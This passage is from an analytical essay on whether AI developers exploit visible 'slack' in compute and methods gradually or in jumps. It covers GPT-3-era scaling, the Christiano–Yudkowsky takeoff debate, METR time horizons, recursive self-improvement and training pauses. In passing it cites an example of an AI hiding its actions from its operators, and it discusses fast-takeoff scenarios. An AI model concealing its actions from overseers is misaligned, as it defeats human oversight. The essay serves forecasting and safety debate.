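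Developers also need computation to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

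The number of developers at the frontier depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models for METR's assessment in early 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released a new model in July, within a week of new ones from OpenAI and Meta. That makes five American companies, on a fairly generous count. Allowing a lag of four to seven months would add Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

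### How many rivals are enough

Five firms may be plenty, because in the models of pre-emption described earlier, two are enough to start a race if each fears that the other will move first. Adding more firms can even reduce the incentive to invest. In the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written soon after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, Jones (2020) pointed out that trained models have no protection comparable to a drug patent. If many companies build similar models, competition drives each company's profit towards zero, and a company that expects this is less likely to spend $1 billion on its own model. Jones doubted that this would matter much while AI still had so much human work to take over.

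Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and would bring in $6 billion for a single seller, $2 billion each for two sellers, or $0.4 billion each for five. If five firms decide in turn and can see what the others have done, the slack still gets used because the first two will invest, though at least some of the others will stay out. If all five have to decide at once, each may hold back for fear that the other four will invest, or all five may invest and lose money.

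Differences of opinion among firms can matter more than the number of firms. Suppose each firm has a 20 per cent chance of concluding that an untried method is worth its cost. If the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 36 per cent with two firms and about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) with five. But if they all trust the same experts and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is 20 per cent however many firms there are.

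### Scaling after GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as Turing-NLG, another large language model of the time. OpenAI's researchers had published "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers add data, parameters and computation. GPT-3 fitted the predicted curve, with no sign that the gains were about to stop. The slack was visible because anyone who read the papers could see that larger models would probably be better.

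Several companies could afford to exploit the slack. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects. Jones thought it entirely plausible that such a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size at Google, Facebook and similar firms within months.

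He recognised several obstacles. The processors for GPT-3 were worth about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A training run a hundred times larger, spread over a year, would therefore have needed about as many processors as Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, and several such projects could have exhausted the supply. Connecting hundreds of thousands of processors might also have required new software that took more than a few months to test.

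Jones himself used a version of the efficient-market argument. He calculated that the cheapest suitable hardware could in theory provide a petaflop/s-day, a standard unit of computation, for $25. At that price, the 3,640 units used to train GPT-3 would have cost $91,000. He strongly suspected that other bottlenecks made this impossible, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

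Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that there was a hardware overhang but didn't expect many organisations to change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Gwern argued that the other laboratories had enough money and hardware but lacked conviction. In Gwern's view, Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term results to risk large sums on speculative research. DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, believed that general intelligence would require researchers to invent brain-like modules one at a time, and felt safe from imitators because it had so much talent and private code.

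OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it couldn't expect to win by DeepMind's methods. In Gwern's account, it bet, as a start-up might, that simple systems would become powerful if they were large enough. As the weaker competitor, it had more reason to try a neglected method, a benefit of rivalry that can't be measured just by counting firms.

At first, events matched Gwern's expectations better. Nine months after Jones's post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project using close to a hundred times GPT-3's computation. Jones agreed that his post now seemed "shrill" and that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still believed AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the money. He saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months.

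Google came close to that a year later with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens of text. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for PaLM, or eight times the 3.14 × 10²³ that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

By then, most other laboratories had changed course. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) reported that several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. In the discussion under Jones's post, Gwern added that DeepMind had moved fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Facebook's laboratory had changed course only grudgingly. Its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, still scoffed at scaling, and Gwern suspected that this discouraged staff from proposing bold projects.

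Gwern's 2022 essay also predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note, Gwern called this its most important wrong prediction. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, panicked the large companies into dropping their caution. Google merged its two laboratories and told the combined one to concentrate on a competitor. Yet Gwern describes the original ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient website. Competitors had had the technical evidence for more than two years, but they learned from ChatGPT's success that the public wanted the product.

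Spending took much longer to reach the scale Jones had in mind. If the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Poleg reports, and that is ten times the cost of GPT-4, then GPT-4 cost tens of millions. Infobae's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 100 to 200 times the $5 million that Jones gave for GPT-3's computation. By this rough comparison, spending took about six years to grow a hundredfold. The increase in computation came sooner because each dollar bought more of it over time.

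A company that thought success unlikely could reasonably have held back. A commenter under Jones's post suggested that Google might be right to wait. Another replied that even if there was a 30 per cent chance of that, a company would be mad not to spend $1 billion on the 70 per cent chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology. On those figures, the investment would break even if the company captured 0.14 per cent of the trillion dollars. If an executive put the chance of success at 1 per cent, the company would have needed to capture 10 per cent to break even, and at 0.1 per cent it would have needed the whole trillion. Everyone had the same published results, so the disagreement was probably about whether they would lead to something that people would pay for.

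After GPT-3, most of the companies able to train much larger models waited a year or more to do so, although the slack was visible and, in hindsight, exploiting it would have been very profitable. When they did act, they increased computation in steps of roughly ten times or less. The limited supply of chips and engineering would have made a hundredfold step difficult anyway. This supports the efficient-market argument's conclusion, that visible slack is exploited gradually, better than its premise, that companies exploit such slack promptly. If chips had been plentiful and the software ready, the same delay could have ended in a much bigger step.

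### Crowded fields

OpenAI's lead over much larger rivals also bears on Christiano's claim that progress becomes smoother as a field grows. One critic objected to Christiano that the claim depends on how the field is defined. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. Start-ups often succeed where large companies have failed, and some make huge profits. A gradualist can always say that the start-up was the only one working on its particular problem. By that reasoning, though, a future AI breakthrough could also come from work on a problem that few others in the industry are pursuing, and the industry's size would not prevent a jump.

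In his reply, Christiano defines a field by a task that people care about, however broad, instead of by a method. He would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing such a task. He accepts that this happens sometimes but thinks it accounts for a small share of technological progress. He says the critic's argument applies equally to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if it were right, abrupt progress should be common in those fields too.

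Christiano also thought that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs a lot of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new method until it has overtaken the old one. In a large field, people usually see its promise and invest heavily well before that. Both methods then improve smoothly, so observers can estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He thought this was true of digital computers, early cars and deep learning. A project can still seem to appear suddenly if its developers work in private for, say, 20 person-years, but he thought such surprises were becoming smaller relative to the field.

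This reply makes the claim easier to test. GPT-3 came from work on very large language models, an uncrowded area of a crowded field, but in 2020 it was the best tool for few of the tasks people paid for. Companies then had years to watch its successors improve. By Christiano's standard, the episode is closer to a gradual overtaking than a sudden one.

Other participants argued that if a field contains many small areas that progress independently, jumps in some will average out with slow periods in others. Suppose a field has 100 areas of equal value and one of them becomes ten times better. The field's value rises by only 9 per cent. But if that area had made up half the field's value, the field would have become 5.5 times as valuable. The critic believes that a few innovations matter far more than the rest, in which case averaging over a broad field removes only some of the jumps.

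Another commenter proposed judging start-ups by their average return, including the failures. If start-ups as a group earned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, investors would clearly be missing opportunities. If the average were 10 per cent, the occasional spectacular success would look like an ordinary reward for risk. The critic replied that this shows at most that people can't predict which start-up will succeed, and that progress can still jump when one does.

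The critic also suspected that Christiano had reversed cause and effect. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of people because ordinary researchers can contribute, while a field that depends on a few great insights stays small. Causation probably runs both ways, but to the extent that the critic is right, the size of today's AI industry is evidence that developers are now making many small improvements and only weak evidence that no large one remains.

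Software may be a partial exception to Christiano's pattern. The critic argued that turning an idea into a working product takes less work in software than elsewhere, because existing processors and operating systems already handle many of the details. A new method might then catch up with the old one before investors notice it. The high cost of frontier models makes this less likely, unless the new method needs very little computation.

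### Costly bills and continued investment

In 2020, executives had to guess whether anyone would pay for large language models. By 2026 people were paying a lot for them, and the doubts were now about whether customers got enough in return and whether developers could recover their costs.

The Business Times' *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models* (2026) reports that early in the year, firms encouraged employees to compete over how much they used AI. By July, some had set tighter limits after receiving unexpectedly large bills, partly because developers such as Anthropic had switched from flat subscriptions to charging by use. One chief executive received a bill for millions of dollars for a single month.

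These bills show what customers pay, which may differ greatly from what they gain. A company can cut its AI use because the results disappoint, or because employees were using an expensive model for jobs a cheap one could do. Some of the evidence fits the second explanation. Customers have been turning to services that choose a suitable model for each task, and to Chinese open models that are less capable but good enough for much everyday work.

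Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic earns roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. But revenue per employee makes these businesses look stronger because it leaves out their spending on chips, which is far higher than most companies'. It also doesn't show whether a model repays its development costs. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so developers can follow the frontier closely without earning much of the revenue.

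Price competition makes future returns harder to predict. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that some other laboratories had very high profit margins and that Meta could charge much less. Meta can finance low prices from its advertising business, while OpenAI probably has less room to do so. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that a price war might hurt margins but was increasing demand. A developer gains overall only if demand grows enough to make up for the lower margin. For example, if an answer costs 60 cents to produce and sells for $1, the developer makes 40 cents. If it cuts the price to 80 cents, it makes 20 cents per answer and must sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

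So far, doubts about returns don't appear to have slowed investment. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But spending might have grown faster if returns had been more certain, and companies committed to some of it before customers started to complain about their bills.

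Cost-conscious customers have had a clearer effect on the kind of slack developers use. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 as doing more work with significantly fewer tokens, and SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 used tokens twice as efficiently as comparable models. When customers resist higher bills, a developer earns more by getting better results from the same chips. Doubts about AI's value can therefore speed up the use of algorithmic slack, even if they eventually discourage companies from buying more hardware.

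Large fixed costs could reduce the number of companies able to exploit the slack. A firm whose capital spending exceeds the cash from its operations has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Borrowing or selling shares gives lenders and shareholders more influence over which projects go ahead. Like the impatient backers of arbitrageurs, they may withdraw from several developers at once. Companies with another large source of income could continue, but some might have less reason to hurry once their rivals had stopped.

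## When value appears only past a threshold

Well-funded companies with competitors may still leave slack unused if exploiting it brings them nothing until they pass some threshold. The premise that partial use brings partial gain would then be false. Christiano's $X comparison depends on this premise, because an investor who funds the half-price project six months early must get something worth selling.

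### Most of the technology, little of the effect

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology need not have even 10 per cent of its impact. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also asks for a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions.

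He thinks smoothness can break down between technology and ability, and between ability and impact. He says AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI methods yet broke the trend in Go performance. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day has more ability but almost no extra impact, because most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell the vaccine. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide all of them might.

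The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are weaker than they look. A shop slightly worse than Amazon loses most of its customers because they can choose Amazon instead. Before Amazon existed, the same shop would have had no better rival, so the example shows only how rivals divide sales. Yudkowsky accepts that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. The efficient-market argument needs little more than this, provided the early money pays for exploiting some of the slack.

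His argument about regulatory permission is harder to answer. If regulators block every modest improvement, only a technology powerful enough to get around them has much effect. Christiano replies that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and he thinks it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

The two also discussed Codex, a model for writing computer code that OpenAI had released shortly before. Christiano expected it to be worth less than $10 million a year at first and to double in value every year, which would make it worth less than $320 million a year by 2026. AI coding has become a far bigger business than that, so his rough estimate was much too low. But the business grew through a series of models that people paid for, as one would expect from the premise about partial gains. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right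 to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two, so the outcome is weak evidence for or against his view.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology", but none has built a spaceship that gets 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. A modest change in brains led to an enormous change in abilities.

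Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could change abruptly, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. AI Impacts notes that this reply implies someone selecting for human-like success could probably make an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat less capable. It adds that human success may owe more to language and other ways of sharing knowledge than to far superior individual minds.

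Yudkowsky replies that the reason for a search doesn't change which designs exist to be found. Evolution reached humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal already adapted to a chimpanzee's life. So there must be small design changes that produce very broad abilities, and AI developers could come across one too. He finds it plausible that the first AI with general intelligence will be weaker than a human. But Christiano's forecast also requires an AI useful enough to double the world economy in four years, yet not general enough to produce something far more powerful during those years.

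Both replies are sound but limited. If weak versions exist, selection for usefulness makes developers more likely to find and sell them. The chimpanzee example is some evidence that weak versions were rare in one design space, but it is a single case, and brains learn differently from language models. Yudkowsky himself thought that training on huge amounts of data offered another route into some fields, one that learned shallower patterns but could cover a lot of material.

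Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if, ten years later, AI were a "pretty big deal" without any "crazy AGI". Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised. After five years, businesses were paying billions of dollars for models that still couldn't do much of their employees' work. By Yudkowsky's standard, this is only mild evidence against his view, and it can't rule out a more general design that nobody has found.

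### A threshold that everyone can see

A threshold can come from outside the technology. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve steadily until one is suddenly good enough to reach the next island. It responds with the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful above 500 metres a second. Makers spend so much to reach that speed that value for money barely changes.

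Invented prices can illustrate what this reply assumes. Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth $100 to its buyer, while a fast one is worth $10,000. A fast gun costs $40,000 to make today, and the cost halves every two years. In four years it will cost $10,000, and makers will start to sell it. Buyers will then get a dollar of value for each dollar they spend, the same as with an ordinary gun, and the value per dollar will double every two years as the cost keeps falling.

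If nobody knows about the threshold, the first fast gun may come much later. Suppose somebody stumbles on it in year eight, when a fast gun costs only $2,500. Value for money then jumps fourfold, and the jump would double with every further two years of delay. Value for money can also jump when everyone knows about the threshold but the solution is cheap. If a simple change to the barrel yields a fast gun for $200, value for money rises fiftyfold as soon as somebody thinks of it. So the gun argument works only if makers know the threshold in advance and costs are high enough to use up most of the gain.

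AI developers know some thresholds in advance, such as the point where a customer-service system becomes much more valuable because it no longer needs supervision. They missed others, such as the public demand that ChatGPT revealed. Their costs also differ from a gunmaker's, since they spend heavily on research and training and can then run copies cheaply. If several developers compete to cross the same threshold, they might together spend as much as crossing it is worth and still have to sell the result at a low price. Customers would then get much more for their money, but the industry as a whole would not.

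Smooth changes in value for money are also little reassurance if a buyer will pay any price for power. A government at war might buy the fast gun for $10,000, and its enemies would face the full jump in speed.

AI Impacts also considers whether humans create a threshold. An AI slightly worse than a person might be worthless to an employer who can hire the person, while one slightly better could replace millions. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and that AI's advantage varies from task to task, so AI would overtake people at different times. People can also use an AI that does part of a job, as drivers do when they navigate by computer. This doesn't work for every ability, since a driver can't use a computer's reaction speed while still doing the steering.

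METR found a gradual crossing of this kind in AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same gain. The model is cheaper than a person only below that budget. Estimates of this budget ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The newer models had begun to compete with people, but only on the easiest improvements. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

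### A job of a hundred steps

Reliability can create a threshold even when ability improves smoothly. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the success rate as the error rate per step is repeatedly halved.

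| Chance of an error at each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 4% | 66% | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

Someone who tests only the 100-step job sees almost complete failure, then success on most attempts after the error rate has halved three times. Researchers have long disputed whether language models really gain abilities this abruptly as they grow, or only appear to because of how the tests are scored. Yudkowsky said a range of abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Christiano thought most such spikes were artefacts of measurement. The table shows how both descriptions can be true, because the error rate falls smoothly but a customer who pays only for finished 100-step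 jobs still sees a sudden change.

The premise about partial gains still holds if customers also have shorter jobs. At an error rate where the 100-step job almost always fails, the 10-step job succeeds two times in three, so developers can earn money from it and use that money to reduce errors further. Checking can also make a system useful long before it is reliable. If somebody can spot and redo a bad block of ten steps, a system with a 1 per cent error rate needs about 111 steps on average to finish the 100-step job. The threshold remains where a mistake is hard to notice or impossible to undo, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that must hide everything or be caught.

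METR's time horizon measures something similar in practice. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon at 50 per cent success was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

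The tasks are much shorter at 80 per cent success. If a model were equally likely to fail in any minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be 32 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon, or just under four hours for Opus 4.6. Its 99 per cent horizon would be ten minutes. METR fits a different curve to its results, so these figures are only illustrations. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, confirms that the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter, although they have grown at a similar rate.

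If horizons double every four months, the simple model implies that customers who need 80 per cent success can use AI for tasks of a given length about six and a half months after those who can accept 50 per cent. Customers who need 99 per cent can do so about two years after that first group. Given the similar growth rate, stricter requirements delay the value, and because customers' requirements differ, the value arrives over time in smaller jumps.

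Critics of METR's method doubt that its tasks resemble real work. Witkin notes that computers score the tasks and that few tasks penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If he is right, progress in useful work is slower than the test scores on the chart suggest.

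The scale can also make progress look uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slight improvement in a model could look like a large leap in the first range. Yet models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, and only 14 to get from there to about 12 hours. Fithian's result makes the recent acceleration look even greater, unless the true figure for Opus 4.6 is near the bottom of its wide interval.

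In November 2026, METR updated its chart with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get steadily better, and then rise quickly. A finer score, such as the hours a researcher would need to repair each design, would give earlier warning of that rise.

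### When AI improves AI

Yudkowsky's most important threshold concerns AI that does AI research. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings each one causes. He says there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between factors of 0.999 and 1.001. By this analogy, Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement would be true but unhelpful, like saying that the first successful nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it was critical.

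The gap takes many generations to appear. If each splitting causes an average of 0.999 others, a single splitting leads to an average of 0.90 splittings in the 100th generation. With a factor of 1.001, the average is 1.11. By the 10,000th generation, the averages are 0.00005 and about 22,000. In a nuclear pile, each generation takes a fraction of a second. If a new generation of AI took three months, 100 generations would take 25 years.

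Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the idea to AI systems that have taken over all software research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 50 per cent more than the last, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 2 / (1 − 0.75), or eight months, in total. Efficiency would become infinite, so in reality some limit would stop the process first.

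They summarise the balance in a number r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes a month. If r is 3, the explosion takes less than three months. If r is 1.001, each doubling is only 0.07 per cent shorter than the last, and the explosion takes about 120 years. Even if r is 0.7, below the threshold, software improves more than thirtyfold in the first year. So barely crossing the threshold makes almost no difference for decades. A jump requires r to be well above 1 when AI takes over the research, or to rise quickly afterwards.

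It may well be above 1. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. These figures come from human research, and most rely on rough measures of the number of researchers. Experiments also need chips, and training each new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think researchers could overcome both obstacles, since better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training.

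The length of a generation may be the firmest limit. Ord shows mathematically that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time taken by each feedback loop quickly approaches zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number", which compares how much a gain in AI ability speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is 1.5 and each generation takes three months, a small gain can multiply at most fivefold in a year, however many researchers or chips a company adds. He also finds that the reproduction number passes smoothly through 1, so self-amplifying progress may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

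In Burtsev's model, an industry can be above the threshold even when none of its laboratories would be alone, so you would miss this by studying only one company. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Together they have a number of 1.1, which is above the threshold. If they kept all their discoveries secret from each other, it would fall to 0.6.

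Full automation could itself be a threshold. If AI did 90 per cent of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time. At 99 per cent it would take a hundredth, so the last few human tasks would matter a great deal. Christiano expects people to be contributing only modestly by the time they drop out, rather than holding everything up. He also argues that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If human-led research doubles AI's abilities in a year, he asks why AI would take over only once it could double them in ten seconds. This reply is strong if AI gradually takes on more of the research, but weaker if one missing skill keeps it from working alone.

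### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how close AI was to the threshold. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helped them that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Their model matches Burtsev's only roughly, but in his terms this is a reproduction number of about 0.6. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

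In November 2026, METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, mostly assisting human researchers. By that estimate, AI that could do only part of the research had already raised the pace by about 70 per cent, which directly supports the premise about partial gains.

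The same employees reported in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if researchers work faster, they may still have to wait for experiments, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to a straight line. METR, however, saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

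Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

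In Burtsev's model, progress can be rapid below the threshold and slow just above it, so a twofold acceleration doesn't show which side Anthropic is on. It would be more useful to measure whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did, after adjusting for how much harder the research has become.

Christiano's case for a gradual crossing also assumes that people use AI for research as soon as it helps. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to do this for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, and then one day became willing.

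## Laws, export controls and pauses that stop slack from being used

A developer may be unable to use AI for research, or any other slack, because a law or its own managers forbid it. The efficient-market argument depends on developers being allowed to act on slack, and these bans remove that permission, however visible and profitable the slack is.

A temporary ban on large training runs could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. During the ban, manufacturers still sell better chips and researchers still find better methods, but nobody is allowed to combine them in a larger model. Once the ban ends, every developer can use all of them. Suppose the computing power available for the largest run normally doubles every year, and better methods also double what each unit of computing power achieves. The largest run then becomes four times as effective each year. The table shows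 how much more effective the first run after a two-year ban could be than the last one before it.

| During the two-year ban | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as before | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Research slows to half its pace | 4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Firms stop adding computing power | none | 4 times | 4 times |
| Both of these happen | none | 2 times | 2 times |

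Even in the first row, AI only returns to its old trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a discontinuity, but people would still face two years of change in one step. That step would come months after the ban ended, because training takes that long. A developer might also avoid a sixteenfold increase in a single run, since methods that work in small tests can fail in large ones.

### Finished models, missing chips and missing power

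Finished models accumulate under a ban on release, and the public could start using them the day the ban ended. Meanwhile, the developer could use them for its own research and so make faster progress in private. But it would lose sales that might have paid for the next model, which limits how much can accumulate during a long ban.

Firms that are banned from buying chips accumulate unused methods and unspent money. No stockpile of chips builds up for them, because the manufacturer sells to other buyers or makes fewer. When the ban ends, the firms still have to order chips, wait for delivery and install them.

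A lack of electricity can leave a finished data centre full of chips that can't run, and all of them could start soon after the power arrives. However, chips are expensive, so few owners would fill a site before they had a connection date. Utilities also connect sites at different times, which spreads the effect on the industry over time.

### One firm or all of them

If only one firm has to pause releases, the best public AI jumps less when the pause ends than if every firm had paused, because rivals keep releasing better models in the meantime. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops releasing models for six months, but keeps improving them privately at the same pace. The rival matches the leader's last public model after two months and is four months past it by the end of the pause. When the leader releases its new model, the best public AI improves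 by two months' worth of progress. If the pause had covered both firms, it would have improved by six months' worth.

If the leader had also stopped training, its return would cause no jump, because the rival would already be ahead. The calculation assumes that the rival can keep up its pace on its own. Followers that depend on copying or distilling the leader's models would slow down too, so pausing a few leading firms could have nearly the same effect as pausing everyone.

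### The case against pausing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One objection was that such a pause would itself be dangerous because it would build up slack.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given the reasoning a month earlier in his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. Shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

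Defenders of this view argue that researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, provided the gap between them is small. Governments tend to regulate what they have already seen. A ban on large training runs would let hardware accumulate and widen the next gap. Agreement may be easier while only a handful of companies are at the frontier. A leading company might therefore do best to use up all the slack, even if this brings AGI closer.

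In one rough calculation from the debate, chips and methods contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops work on methods while chips keep improving. When the pause ends, developers have three months' worth of unused progress from better chips. The world gets six more months with today's AI, but three fewer months between today's AI and any more powerful system. On these figures, the pause does harm if a month in that later period is worth more than two months now. Opponents of a pause think later months are worth much more, because safety researchers will have stronger systems to study.

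The case that a pause builds up slack relies on the efficient-market argument being right when there is no pause. If developers normally use slack as it appears, a ban is one of the few ways a large amount of it can accumulate.

### Slower chips, staged restarts and thresholds

One reply is that a pause would also slow the growth in computing power. If chips improved at half their usual rate during the six months, only a month and a half of progress would have built up by the end. The pause would then do harm only if a month later on were worth four months now.

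How much the pause slowed chip purchases would depend on how long people expected it to last. If everyone knew it would end after six months, firms would probably keep their orders and factories would keep running. Investors would be reluctant to pay for chips that might stand idle for years if the end date were unknown. Firms would still buy chips to serve customers, though, and could switch some of them to training later. To prevent that buildup, a government could limit chip production directly, which should be easier to monitor than research because it depends on a few specialised companies.

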